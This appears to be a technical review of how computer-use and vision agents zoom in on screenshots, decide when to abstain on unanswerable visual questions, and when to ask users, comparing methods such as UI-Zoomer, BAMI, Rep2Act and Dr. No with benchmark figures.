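1. The software runs the model eight times on the full screenshot, with enough randomness for the boxes to differ.
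2. It measures how well the boxes agree. For each pair, it divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover, which gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones, and then averages over all pairs.
3. It adds the average token confidence of the eight answers. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
4. If the sum is above a threshold, the agent doesn't zoom. It uses the box that has the most support from the others.
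5. Otherwise, the software drops the two boxes farthest from the median centre and crops the screenshot around the other six. It runs the model once more on the enlarged crop and converts the answer back to a position on the full screen.

The agreement measure is stricter for small targets. Two boxes 20 pixels square, offset horizontally by 5 pixels, score 0.60, while two boxes 200 pixels wide with the same offset score 0.95. The gate therefore zooms more readily on small targets, which makes sense because they lose the most detail in downscaling.

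The size of the crop depends on how far apart the guesses are and how large their boxes are. For each direction, the software adds the variance of the box centres to the square of a quarter of the box's size, then takes the square root. Multiplying the result by a constant, 2.5 in the main experiment, gives half the side of the crop. Suppose three of the six boxes are centred 900 pixels from the left edge and three at 1,300, all 40 pixels wide and at the same vertical position. The variance of the centres is 40,000 and the box adds 100, so the square root is about 200 and the crop is about 1,000 pixels wide. The software makes the crop square, so on a 3840×2160 display it covers about 12% of the screen and includes both candidates. If all six boxes coincided, the formula would give a crop only 50 pixels wide, so Tang and colleagues set a minimum of 512.

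UI-Zoomer was tested on three open clicking agents and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the method. ScreenSpot-v2 results were not reported for the largest model.

| | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6 → 41.0 | 13.3 → 23.6 | 87.2 → 91.4 |
| GUI-G²-7B | 48.7 → 61.4 | 24.7 → 32.9 | 93.6 → 93.8 |
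| UI-Venus-7B | 50.0 → 61.8 | 24.4 → 33.7 | 94.0 → 94.9 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 59.2 → 67.8 | 30.9 → 40.4 | – |

The paper's headline gains of 13.4%, 10.3% and 4.2% are in percentage points, and all three are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest of the four models. On ScreenSpot-v2, the gain for GUI-G²-7B is two or three tasks out of more than 1,200, which could easily be chance. Tang and colleagues also tuned the threshold and the crop constant for each combination of model and benchmark, and they describe no separate tuning set, so the gains on new screens are probably somewhat smaller.

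The closer view can find targets that all eight guesses on the full screenshot missed. For UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the paper lists a "pass@8" accuracy of 58.2%, which normally means that at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 58.2% of tasks. UI-Zoomer reached 61.8%, more than it could have by always picking the best of the eight guesses.

Tang and colleagues report that icons gained slightly more than text on ScreenSpot-Pro, an average of 12.5 points compared with 11.1, and suggest that small, ambiguous elements benefit most from extra resolution. On UI-Vision, text gained more than icons for all four models. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text targets gained 18.8 points and icons 8.4. A sharper view of a word is often enough for a model to find the right button, but with an unfamiliar icon the model still has to work out what the icon does.

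### Is it better to zoom every time?

On ScreenSpot-Pro, Tang and colleagues got their best results with UI-Venus-7B by zooming on almost every task. They varied the gate's threshold, and accuracy rose as the gate sent more tasks to the zoom. With a threshold of 0.6, the software zoomed on 46% of the tasks and the agent hit 57.6% of all targets. With a threshold of 1.0, the software zoomed on 97% and the agent hit 61.8%.

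The experiment shows that the gate identifies the tasks where zooming helps most. Zooming on the 46% of tasks with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 50.0% to 57.6%, a net gain of about one target for every six zooms, although some of the gain came from the vote among the eight guesses on the other tasks. Raising the threshold to 1.0 added about 800 zooms and 67 hits, or one hit for every twelve zooms. Those extra zooms are still worthwhile if the penalty is 2 for a wrong click and 0.1 for a zoom, because each one reduces the expected penalty from wrong clicks by about 0.17.

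Another of their experiments shows that the gate adds little on this benchmark. They ran the method with each of the gate's two signals alone, again with a threshold of 1.0. Neither signal alone can exceed 1, so both versions should have zoomed on every task. Their accuracies were 60.8% and 61.1%, compared with 61.8% for the full gate. The two versions should do the same thing but differ by 0.3 points, so part of the full gate's lead of 0.7 to 1.0 points may be chance.

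Everyday screens are different. On ScreenSpot-v2, sending nearly every task to the zoom nearly doubled the running time and lowered accuracy below that of the model without zooming. The same happened with DiMo-GUI, an earlier method that crops repeatedly at a fixed ratio. It lowered accuracy on this benchmark from 81.8% to 77.2% and lengthened the run from 36 minutes to 6 hours and 43 minutes. (The paper lists 89.2% for DiMo-GUI in another table, presumably with a different base model.)

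So a gate may mainly need to detect the kind of screen. An agent that works in 4K professional software could zoom before every click and lose little, while one that fills in ordinary web forms could zoom rarely. A gate is most useful for an agent that uses both kinds of screen.

Among methods that zoom, RegionFocus is the fairest comparison for UI-Zoomer, because Tang and colleagues ran both on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On ScreenSpot-Pro, RegionFocus reached 32.1% and UI-Zoomer 41.0%. In their text, they instead compare the 32.1% with the 61.8% of UI-Venus-7B, a much stronger model.

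### A closer view and a second opinion

Before choosing a remedy, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues investigated why models miss in *BAMI*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. They took 50 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro by TianXi-Action-7B, an open clicking agent. For each miss, they hid random parts of the screenshot and had the model predict again, 300 times in all, then mapped where the predictions fell.

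| Cause | Misses out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model found the target but clicked beside it | 10 |
| A similar element or misleading wording drew the model away | 27 |
| The model did not recognise the target at all | 7 |
| Other | 6 |

Higher resolution addresses the first cause directly, may help with the second if the look-alikes differ in small details, and does nothing for the third. The sample is small and comes from one model, but it suggests why zooming leaves so many misses on this benchmark.

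BAMI crops the screenshot around the model's first prediction, to between 50% and 70% of its original size, and runs the model on the crop. It then blanks out the predicted box and runs the model again, so that the model has to name a different candidate. A second model (for example, GPT-5) chooses between the two or three candidates by following written rules, such as preferring interactive elements to labels. BAMI runs this process twice.

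Zooming in and choosing among candidates together raised TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 51.9% to 57.8%. Zooming alone gave 55.2% and choosing alone gave 54.3%. These gains add up to 5.7 points, close to the combined 5.9, so the two steps seem to correct mostly different errors. GPT-5 may contribute knowledge that the clicking model lacks, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without it, training an 8-billion-parameter model to choose instead. Accuracy was still 56.2%.

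Neither paper compares BAMI with UI-Zoomer. UI-Zoomer's gain is about twice as large for a model that starts at a similar level (11.8 points for UI-Venus-7B), but the base models and the amount of computation differ. UI-Zoomer runs the clicking model eight or nine times per click. BAMI runs it about four to six times and also calls the second model.

The best crop size also differs between the papers. With BAMI, crops below 40% of the original size hurt accuracy because they lost too much context. In Tang and colleagues' tests of fixed crop sizes, the tightest crop was the most accurate, with 61.4% at a ratio of 0.3, compared with 59.6% at 0.5 and 55.2% at 0.8. A likely reason is that BAMI centres its crop on a single prediction, while UI-Zoomer uses eight and discards the outliers, so its tight crops are less likely to leave out the target. UI-Zoomer's variable crop reached 61.8%, only 0.4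 points above the best fixed one.

### What deployed agents can do

Claude can request a zoom itself. Zoom is on by default in the current version of Anthropic's computer use tool, but developers had to turn it on in the previous version. Claude gives the corners of a region, and the application returns that region, captured at full resolution, as an image no larger than a normal screenshot. According to Anthropic, a screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens, so a zoom uses about that many and adds a round trip to the model.

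A zoom helps only if Claude sees the result before acting. If Claude zooms in on an invoice total and clicks Pay in the same reply, the payment goes through before Claude sees the enlarged digits.

After a zoom, the tool also requires Claude to give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot, a conversion that UI-Zoomer does in software. On a 4K display with 1280×720 screenshots, each step in those coordinates covers three display pixels. Claude may identify a checkbox correctly in the enlarged view and still have to estimate its position in the full screenshot.

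More pixels don't necessarily help. Anthropic tested cutting screenshots into tiles and sending them separately to Claude's 4.6 and 4.7 models, which also delivers more detail, and found no consistent improvement in click accuracy.

OpenAI's computer tool has no zoom among its nine actions, which are click, double click, drag, move, scroll, type, press keys, wait and take a screenshot. Instead, OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at their original resolution, which avoids much of the loss of detail that makes a zoom necessary. If a screenshot is too large, OpenAI recommends scaling it down to 1440×900 or 1600×900.

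For its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different arrangement, in which the model writes short programs that operate the computer. In the Python version, the program can take a screenshot, keep it as an image and choose which image to return. The model could therefore have the program return only the invoice total, cropped from a full-resolution screenshot, although OpenAI's guide doesn't describe this use.

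In Google's sample code, the agent works in a 1440×900-pixel browser window. A screenshot of that size needs little or no downscaling, but small text in it has few pixels to begin with, and capturing a region again would return the same pixels.

### Does the model zoom at the right moment?

An agent that can zoom may still zoom on the wrong readings. Anthropic says Claude zooms when a question concerns small text or elements that are illegible in the screenshot, such as file names in a sidebar. If Claude doesn't zoom when expected, Anthropic suggests asking about a specific region, so the prompt influences whether Claude looks again. Zooming only when something is illegible can also miss errors, because models misread sharp digits too.

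To test whether a model zooms when it is wrong, one would record its first reading of every case, then compare the error rates of the cases it zoomed on and those it didn't. The agent that misreads 30 of 100 poor scans and nine of 900 clean invoices makes 39 errors. If it zooms on 100 invoices at random, it will look again at about four of those errors. If it zooms on all the poor scans, it will look again at 30. It would still miss the nine errors on clean invoices, so even a large difference in error rates wouldn't show that the agent can detect its own misreadings of clean invoices.

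UI-Zoomer doesn't show whether models can decide for themselves when to zoom, because a software gate outside the model decides for them. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with both of the gate's signals. With the gate's threshold at 0.6, 29% of the clicks that passed without a zoom missed. With the threshold at 1.0, about 6.5% missed, but only 46 of the 1,581 tasks passed. Tang and colleagues also mention GUI-Eyes, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to call a zoom tool.

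### Taking a new picture

An agent with a camera can take a second picture that captures evidence missing from the first. Enlarging a stored photograph can only recover detail that the software removed when it shrank the image for the model. If the photograph is blurred or dark, or the needed information is outside the frame, a person or the agent has to take another one.

When a blind person photographs a paper invoice and asks for the total, the system cannot ask them whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, so the quick question from the payment example is not available. The remaining options are another photograph, help from a sighted person, or no answer. The system can make the next photograph more useful by naming the fault, as in "The right edge is cut off. Move the phone to the right."

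Suppose each new photograph takes the user 0.5 units of effort. If a vague message such as "The picture is unclear" leads to a readable total 40% of the time, the user needs 2.5 new photographs on average, or 1.25 units of effort. If a specific instruction works 80% of the time, the user needs 1.25 new photographs on average, or about 0.63 units. However, a wrong instruction is worse than a vague one, because a user who can't see the picture can't tell that the instruction is wrong. The system therefore has to identify what is wrong with the photograph, which is harder than detecting that it is bad.

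A robot can move its own camera, but it has to choose a movement that will reveal something. The kitchen robot is facing two identical jars with their labels to the wall, and one of them holds the sugar. Suppose the penalty is 10 for fetching the wrong jar, 1 for asking a question and 0.3 for each movement. Picking a jar at random gives an average penalty of 5. If the robot turns one jar around and can read the label, it can work out which jar holds the sugar for a penalty of 0.3. Moving the camera closer also adds 0.3 but only gives a sharper picture of a blank side, so the robot still has to ask, for a total of 1.3.

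Unlike a crop, a new camera position also changes the glare, the shadows and whatever is blocking the view. If the model reads the label the same way from two angles, that is better evidence that the reading is correct than two matching readings of the same photograph.

### When looking again fails

Zooming in on a screenshot cannot recover detail that the screen never showed. On a small virtual display, the digits of an invoice may be only a few pixels tall, and an enlarged image of them will be blocky. The agent has to enlarge the page instead, with the browser's zoom or the program's text size, so that the computer draws the digits again with more pixels. Anthropic gives Claude Code users similar advice, to make text larger in the app instead of changing the display's resolution. Enlarging the page doesn't work for a scanned invoice, because the page contains only the pixels the scanner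 recorded.

A crop can also remove the context needed to interpret a detail. An enlarged "1,880" may be the total, the subtotal or last month's balance, and the label that identifies it may be at the other end of the line, outside the crop. Tang and colleagues saw several versions of this problem on ScreenSpot-Pro. Square crops gave 61.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for crops that followed the shape of the spread. When a crop ran over the edge of the screen, moving it inwards at full size gave 61.8%, cutting it off at the edge gave 60.3%, and shrinking it gave 58.5%.

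On the final run, UI-Zoomer gives the model only the crop. Claude's zoom adds the enlarged region to a conversation that already contains the full screenshot, so the model can use both. That should reduce the loss of context, though the model may still attend to the wrong image.

The crop may also be in the wrong place. UI-Zoomer chooses it from the model's first guesses, so if all eight cluster around the wrong toolbar, the target is outside the crop and the last run can't find it. Varied guesses make this less likely. When Tang and colleagues reduced the randomness from 0.9 to 0.1, the guesses became nearly identical and accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.5%. Near-identical guesses also raise the agreement score, so the gate may skip the zoom even when the guesses are wrong.

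Even a well-placed crop didn't help the model tell some similar icons apart. In the failures that Tang and colleagues show, several similar icons are close together and the right one is tiny. The model sees them enlarged and still picks the wrong one.

The most expensive failure is a repeated mistake that the agent counts as confirmation. Suppose the agent reads the total as 1,880, zooms in, and reads 1,880 again, each time with 90% confidence. If the two readings were independent and only 1,830 and 1,880 were possible, the odds for 1,880 would be 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. That is above the 98% threshold, so the agent pays. But if the second reading only repeats a habit of the same model, like the habits of some Treasury agents, the chance of being right is still 90%. Paying then costs 5 on average, plus 0.1 for the zoom, whereas asking a question would have cost 1.

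A second look is more informative if the model can't just repeat its first answer. BAMI prevents this for clicks by blanking out the first choice. For an invoice digit first read as 8, the software could ask the model what the digit would be if it were not an 8, then use an independent check, such as the line items, to choose between the two candidates.

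## Do models decline when the image cannot settle the matter?

Models usually answer anyway, unless the prompt raises the possibility that the image is insufficient. In the most careful test so far, models answered more than 80% of the questions that the photograph could not settle. When asked whether the photograph was sufficient, the same models recognised most of these cases, but some also rejected many questions they could have answered. The hidden states of at least some models contain information about whether the evidence is missing. Attempts to use this information to make models decline have worked well only on questions like those used to develop the methods.

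A question is answerable if the image contains the evidence needed to answer it, so answerability depends on the question as well as the image. A photograph of an invoice with its bottom edge cut off shows who the supplier is but not the total. If the total is in the picture and the model misreads it, a question about the total is still answerable.

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones. Useful tests therefore include answerable questions too, and report both the share of unanswerable questions the model declines and the share of answerable questions it wrongly declines.

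### How benchmarks make a question unanswerable

Most benchmarks start with answerable questions and break them:

- MM-UPD deletes the correct choice from a multiple-choice question, offers choices that don't fit the question, or pairs the question with an unrelated image.
- UNK-VQA covers or duplicates objects in photographs, or rewrites the question so that it no longer fits the picture.
- TUBench blanks out cells in tables, among other methods.

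For *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 3D rooms, placed furniture between the camera and a target object, and rendered each view with and without the obstruction. The target's visible share is the number of its pixels visible with the obstruction divided by the number visible without it. If less than 5% of a bookshelf is visible, questions about its size and position count as unanswerable, but the question of whether it is visible is still answerable.

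Other benchmarks use photographs that lack the evidence to begin with. VizWiz collects pictures taken by blind people, which are often blurred or badly framed. VAD-R, which He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, introduced in September, uses unedited photographs and labels why each unanswerable question can't be answered. Its 926 unanswerable questions have these causes, and one question can have several:

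| Cause | Share of questions | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or too low in resolution | 52% | The number of birds on a distant roof |
| Hidden behind something | 44% | The number of chair legs behind a tablecloth |
| Outside the frame | 11% | The colour of a car's rear bumper when only the front is in the picture |
| Unreadable text | 11% | The name on a faded sign |
| Not in the scene at all | 10% | The breed of a dog when there is no dog |
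| Needs outside information | 2% | What the owner paid for the car |

An agent should respond differently to different causes. Moving closer may help with the birds, but no photograph will show what the car cost.

### When the construction gives the answer away

Making questions unanswerable in a standard way can leave traces that reveal which ones were altered. He and Chen looked for such traces by training a small classifier on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier had to predict whether a question was answerable when the model had received only the image, or only the question and its answer choices. Without such traces, neither input alone should be enough, since answerability depends on how the image and text fit together.

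On TUBench's table questions, the image-only classifier was right 99.67% of the time, because it only had to learn that tables with blank cells go with unanswerable questions. On MM-UPD, the text-only classifier was right on 90% of questions overall and on 99.84% of those whose correct choice had been deleted.

If every question about a damaged table needs the blank cell, a model can score well by refusing whenever it sees a gap, without comparing the question with the image. Training on such questions may teach the same shortcut. An agent that learned it would refuse to read the supplier's name from an invoice with an empty discount field. One remedy would be to ask two questions about each damaged table, one that needs the blank cell and one that doesn't.

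To keep such cues out of VAD-R, He and Chen had a large Qwen model write questions about the photographs, of which 30,386 passed a first quality filter. They trained a classifier on the question text alone and kept roughly the third that were hardest for it to classify. These included 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked each of these against its photograph, and only 926 passed. He and Chen balanced them with the same number of answerable questions. On the 300 test questions, the text-only and image-only classifiers both scored slightly below chance.

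That result is encouraging but not conclusive. The test uses features from the same model that did the filtering, and 300 questions may be too few for a classifier to find a subtle cue. The labels aren't perfect either. A human expert audited 100 test questions and confirmed 93.

### Answering compared with being asked

He and Chen put the test questions to eleven models in two ways. In the direct condition, the model received only the image and the question, and Qwen3.6-27B judged whether the reply was an answer or a refusal. In the other condition, the prompt asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone, and the model had to reply yes or no. The table shows how often some of the models declined, in percent:

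| | Unanswerable, direct | Unanswerable, asked | Answerable, direct | Answerable, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 3.3 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 2.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 23.2 |

When asked whether questions were answerable, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified nearly every unanswerable one but also rejected most of the answerable ones. Much of its change is therefore a general shift towards "no". GPT-5.4-mini changed more selectively, identifying 89% of the unanswerable questions and rejecting only 10% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B's score of 96.7% is inflated because the benchmark contains only questions that this model had already found unanswerable.

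The direct condition may also be a little harsh, since someone who asks how many birds are on a distant roof may be content with "about five", and the judge presumably counted that as an answer. Models declined more often when the missing evidence was text. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 48% of the unanswerable questions about text and symbols and 8% of those about counting, though the test set has only 21 unanswerable text questions.

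Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found the same pattern in April with larger models and harder material. They made 2,079 questions from two existing benchmarks, one of university-level science problems with figures and one of long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable in 22 ways. With a standard prompt that allowed abstention without emphasizing it, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable science questions and 2.0% of the unanswerable document questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% and 17.0%, respectively.

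With an added clause that spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer, GPT-5's figures rose to 37% and 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 42% and 71%. The share of answerable questions that the models got right fell by one to seven points, a much better trade-off than Claude Haiku 4.5's on VAD-R.

Asking for a confidence rating helped too. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the software treated a rating of 3 or lower as a refusal. With this rule, the system declined 59% of the unanswerable document questions, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%. Madhusudhan and colleagues chose the cutoff of 3 on the same questions, so the 59% figure is somewhat optimistic. Still, GPT-5 often gave lower ratings to its answers to unanswerable questions, even though it answered those questions without refusing when it wasn't asked for a rating.

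When a second model instance checked each answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 94% of the unanswerable document questions under the stricter clause, compared with 71% alone, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 65% to 45%. Allowing the two instances up to three rounds of discussion didn't improve this trade-off.

### Which gaps do models notice?

Models seem to notice missing evidence most easily when the gap is obvious. Madhusudhan and colleagues compared the types of change using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the stricter clause and step-by-step reasoning:

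| Change | Declined |
|---|---|
| **Science questions** | |
| Question rewritten to need information that isn't available | 78.5% |
| Conflicting or missing constraints, so that several answers fit | 45.8% |
| Image blurred, darkened or partly covered | 43.3% |
| Parts of the image masked or cropped away | 26.2% |
| **Document questions** | |
| Evidence or whole page removed | 86.4% |
| Numbers or table columns corrupted | 71.4% |
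| Question shifted to a period the document doesn't cover | 64.8% |
| Contradictory caption or changed units added | 37.6% |

A masked figure still shows enough to suggest an answer, and the model tries to reconstruct the rest. Some groups are small (the science groups have 48 to 80 questions each), but the differences between the top and bottom rows are too large to be due to chance.

The most obvious case is when the image is missing altogether. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the images deleted. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 declined only 2% of Madhusudhan and colleagues' unanswerable document questions under the standard prompt. The two tests differ in prompts and possibly in settings, but together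 they suggest that a model can learn to detect a missing image without learning to detect a missing page or figure.

Occlusion is harder for models. In the spatial study, the answer choices always included "Cannot determine", and a model choosing at random would have picked it on 23% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5-mini picked it on 8.4% of them and GPT-5.4 on 21.1%. GPT-4o picked it on 63.6%, but got only 43.7% of the answerable questions right. None of the eight models exceeded 51.4% on both kinds of question. Abstention tended to rise only weakly as less of the target remained visible, and some models rarely abstained even when less than 5% was left. The same models usually answered correctly when asked whether the target was visible, so they could often tell that it was hidden but still gave its size or position.

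The misleading views are more worrying for robots. For example, Zhang and colleagues moved the camera towards the smaller of two chairs so that it looked larger, then asked which was physically larger. They also used pairs of equal size. Seven of the eight models gave the answer that matched the appearance between 55% and 68% of the time. Perspective cues sometimes reveal the true sizes, so an ideal model wouldn't always abstain, but it shouldn't confidently give the wrong answer.

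GPT-5.4 was also tested on whether it would request a better view. When told to choose one of five views, it picked the most informative one 70.9% of the time. In another test, it could either answer from the misleading view or abstain and then choose, and it succeeded 28.5% of the time. It answered correctly at once in about 16% of cases and abstained in about 17%. If these figures come from the same runs, it chose the right view in roughly three quarters of the cases in which it abstained. Its main problem was that it rarely abstained when it needed another view, which better camera control wouldn't fix.

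### Does the model register the gap and answer anyway?

He and Chen think so, based on the models' hidden states. They averaged the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately over answerable and unanswerable training questions and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored new questions by their position along this direction. They computed one direction from prompts that ask whether the question is answerable and applied it to the hidden states just before the model answers directly. The scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for hidden states from the answerability prompts themselves. For the 7B model, both figures were about 0.94.

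The model's hidden states therefore carry much the same signal about answerability whether or not the prompt asks about it. But when it answers directly, the 3B model declines only 13% of the unanswerable questions. He and Chen suggest that training overwhelmingly rewards answering, which would push a model to answer even when its hidden states indicate that the evidence is insufficient.

The signal may track something much narrower than missing evidence in general. He and Chen trained a method on VAD-R to use it (described below), which ranked the 3B model's questions with an AUROC of 0.93 on VAD-R but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.58 on UNK-VQA. TUBench's code, geometry and tables look very different from photographs, which may explain the drop there, but UNK-VQA uses everyday pictures. A classifier can learn a pattern that holds across one dataset but has little to do with how the model would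 judge a new case.

The spatial study by Zhang and colleagues gives a clearer counterexample. A classifier reading Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations could easily tell which of the two objects looked larger in the picture, but barely beat chance at telling which was physically larger. The model seems to lack the information that would make it doubt the picture, rather than withhold it, so methods for drawing out hidden knowledge would not help.

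Both accounts can be true of the same model. A masked or distant object may leave a usable trace while a misleading view leaves none. Behaviour alone can't distinguish them, because the model answers either way.

### Training a model to decide first

In He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, the model first writes A (answerable) or U (unanswerable), then its reasoning, then an answer or an explanation of what is missing. Training teaches a small classifier to predict from the model's later layers whether the question is answerable, and it widens the gap between the model's scores for A and U. It also teaches the model to make the rest of its reply follow the chosen letter, since a model may write U and then answer anyway. At run time, the software averages the classifier's probability with the model's own probability for the letter.

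On VAD-R, the 3B model correctly answered or declined 86.3% of questions, up from 56.7%. Training only the internal signal to resemble the one from the asked condition added just 0.7 points to ordinary fine-tuning, so the decision had to be part of the output.

Training also made the model decline some answerable questions. Before training, it declined none of the 150 answerable test questions and 20 of the 150 unanswerable ones. Afterwards it declined 20 and 129. That is an excellent result on a balanced test, but few users ask unanswerable questions half the time. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, with Rep2Act the model would correctly decline about 36 more of them and wrongly decline about 127 answerable ones.

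Outside VAD-R, the improvement is much smaller. The 3B model's share of correct decisions rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. The paper reports that Rep2Act beat GPT-4o under TUBench's official scoring (53.3 against 52.2), but the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 53.5.

### Steering the features that go with refusal

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, left the model's weights alone and changed its hidden states while it ran. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands (32,768 here). Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden states. Their method works like this:

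1. They built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, 20,000 of them unanswerable, each with an "Unanswerable" option.
2. They kept the questions that the model handled correctly and looked for features that were much more active when it abstained than when it answered, and the reverse.
3. When a new question comes in, the software adds the directions of the top three abstention features to the hidden state at one layer and subtracts those of the top three answering features. It does this only while the model reads the prompt.
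4. A gate scales the change by how active the abstention features already are. With the published settings, the gate is 0.88 for a question with the average activity of the abstaining cases and 0.12 for one with the average of the answering cases.

On UNK-VQA, with LLaVA-1.6 7B, an older open model, the results in percent were:

| | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
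| No change | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Prompt that tells the model to abstain | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Fixed bonus of 2 for the "Unanswerable" option | 29.4 | 53.8 | 38.0 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

Dr. No declined 17 more of every 100 unanswerable questions and lost 6 correct answers per 100 answerable ones. If every lost answer became a refusal, the method would increase the number of correct responses only where more than about a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a refusal, the break-even point would fall to about 4%.

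The choice of features matters, because steering with randomly chosen ones left the harmonic mean at 35.6. But Dr. No has only a small lead over the simplest alternative, a fixed bonus for the "Unanswerable" option whatever the question. A bonus of 2, which did best on the test questions, came within 0.7 points of Dr. No, just inside the lower end of its 95% interval of 38.0 to 39.5. The bonus Hasanov and colleagues had selected beforehand scored 36.3. Turning up Dr. No's strength also trades correct answers for refusals, with correct answers falling from 35.7% at the lowest setting to 29.5% at the highest and refusals rising from 38.1% to 54.4%.

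On MM-UPD, a pair of questions counts only if the model answers the solvable version and declines the broken one. Dr. No raised the share of pairs that counted from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image, and from 24.6% to 30.2% when the correct choice was missing, where a plain threshold on the answer's log probability gave 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues explain that when the correct choice is missing, the image and question still point to a sensible answer, so the model has to notice that none of the choices matches it. Averaged over the three parts of MM-UPD, the threshold (48.1%) and the abstention prompt (46.8%) did better than Dr. No alone (44.4%). Combining Dr. No with the prompt gave 49.2%, with an interval that includes the threshold's result.

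All of these tests include "Unanswerable" as a choice, so they don't show whether steering would make a model decline on its own, as VAD-R's direct condition requires. Steering adds only about 1% to running time, but it needs access to the model's hidden states and an autoencoder trained for that model.

### Why a blank loses to a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that has no idea which of four choices is right earns 0.25 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores better than abstaining, however unsure the model is, and developers who select models by such scores will tend to pick those that guess. Hasanov and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Adam Kalai and co-workers, which argues that scoring language models on accuracy encourages them to make things up.

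Deducting points for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, by the same logic as the reject rule. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a blank scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a deduction of 1 point and 90% for a deduction of 9. A benchmark would have to deduct 49 points for each wrong answer to match the 98% threshold for the invoice payment.

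Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to guess when it rewards only right answers. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a hard question, of which two are lucky guesses that turn out right, five are wrong and one is a refusal. The average reward is 0.25, and the refusal gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. Training therefore makes the refusal and the wrong answers less likely and the lucky guesses more likely. If every question in the training set has an answer, the model never gets a reward for declining.

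This may explain why stating the consequences of an error had such a large effect in Madhusudhan and colleagues' experiment. The clause changed the usual scoring so that a blank was better than a wrong answer, and the models adjusted without retraining.

### When the button isn't there

For a computer-use agent, an unanswerable question is often an instruction whose target doesn't exist. For example, a user might ask the agent to click "Export" on a page that has no such button, perhaps because the account lacks permission. OSWorld-G, one of the desktop benchmarks in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, includes some such instructions, and the correct response is to decline them.

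Many clicking agents have no natural way to decline. They output a position, and any position is a click on something. Training can reinforce this. Under HyperClick's reward, for example, an agent that wrote "there is no Export button" would presumably earn no points for format or for hitting the target. A language model that answers questions can refuse in words, but developers have to add an equivalent to a clicking agent's list of actions.

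Methods for improving clicks also need an option to decline. If the target is absent, all of BAMI's candidates are wrong, so choosing between them helps only if the options include "none of these". Zooming in on the model's guesses likewise shows the wrong controls in greater detail, and the model still has to click one of them.

An error guarantee can also fail when some instructions have no target. Suppose a developer sets a threshold using tasks that all have a target, and 5% of the accepted clicks miss. In use, the agent accepts 1,000 similar clicks and another 50 for instructions with no target. All 50 are errors, and adding them to the 50 expected misses gives 100 errors in 1,050 clicks, or 9.5%. For the guarantee to hold, the calibration set has to contain infeasible instructions in about the same proportion as users will give them.

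Detecting unfamiliar screens doesn't solve this. A density estimate can flag a program the agent has never seen, even when the Export button is visible. It can also miss that the button is absent from a page the agent has used a hundred times, because nothing about that screen looks unusual. The agent has to compare the instruction with what is on the screen, which a classifier given only the question or only the image cannot do.

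## When should an agent ask the user, and does it ask at the right moments?

An agent should ask when it is still unsure after a second look, a mistake would matter, and the user can settle the question. Most published agents that ask do so for other reasons, such as an incomplete instruction, a pop-up or a sensitive action. Two phone agents that score every step also ask when a click is likely to be wrong, but the scores don't show whether the agent misread the screen or made a bad plan. Evidence on timing is limited because most tests automatically give the agent a correct answer to every question.

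### What a useful question contains

Suppose the agent has read the invoice total as 1,880 and zoomed in, but is still unsure of the third digit. It could ask: "The total looks like 1,880, but the third digit may be a 3, which would make it 1,830. I'm about to pay this amount and can't reverse the payment. What total does the invoice show?" The agent should include an enlarged image of the total with the question.

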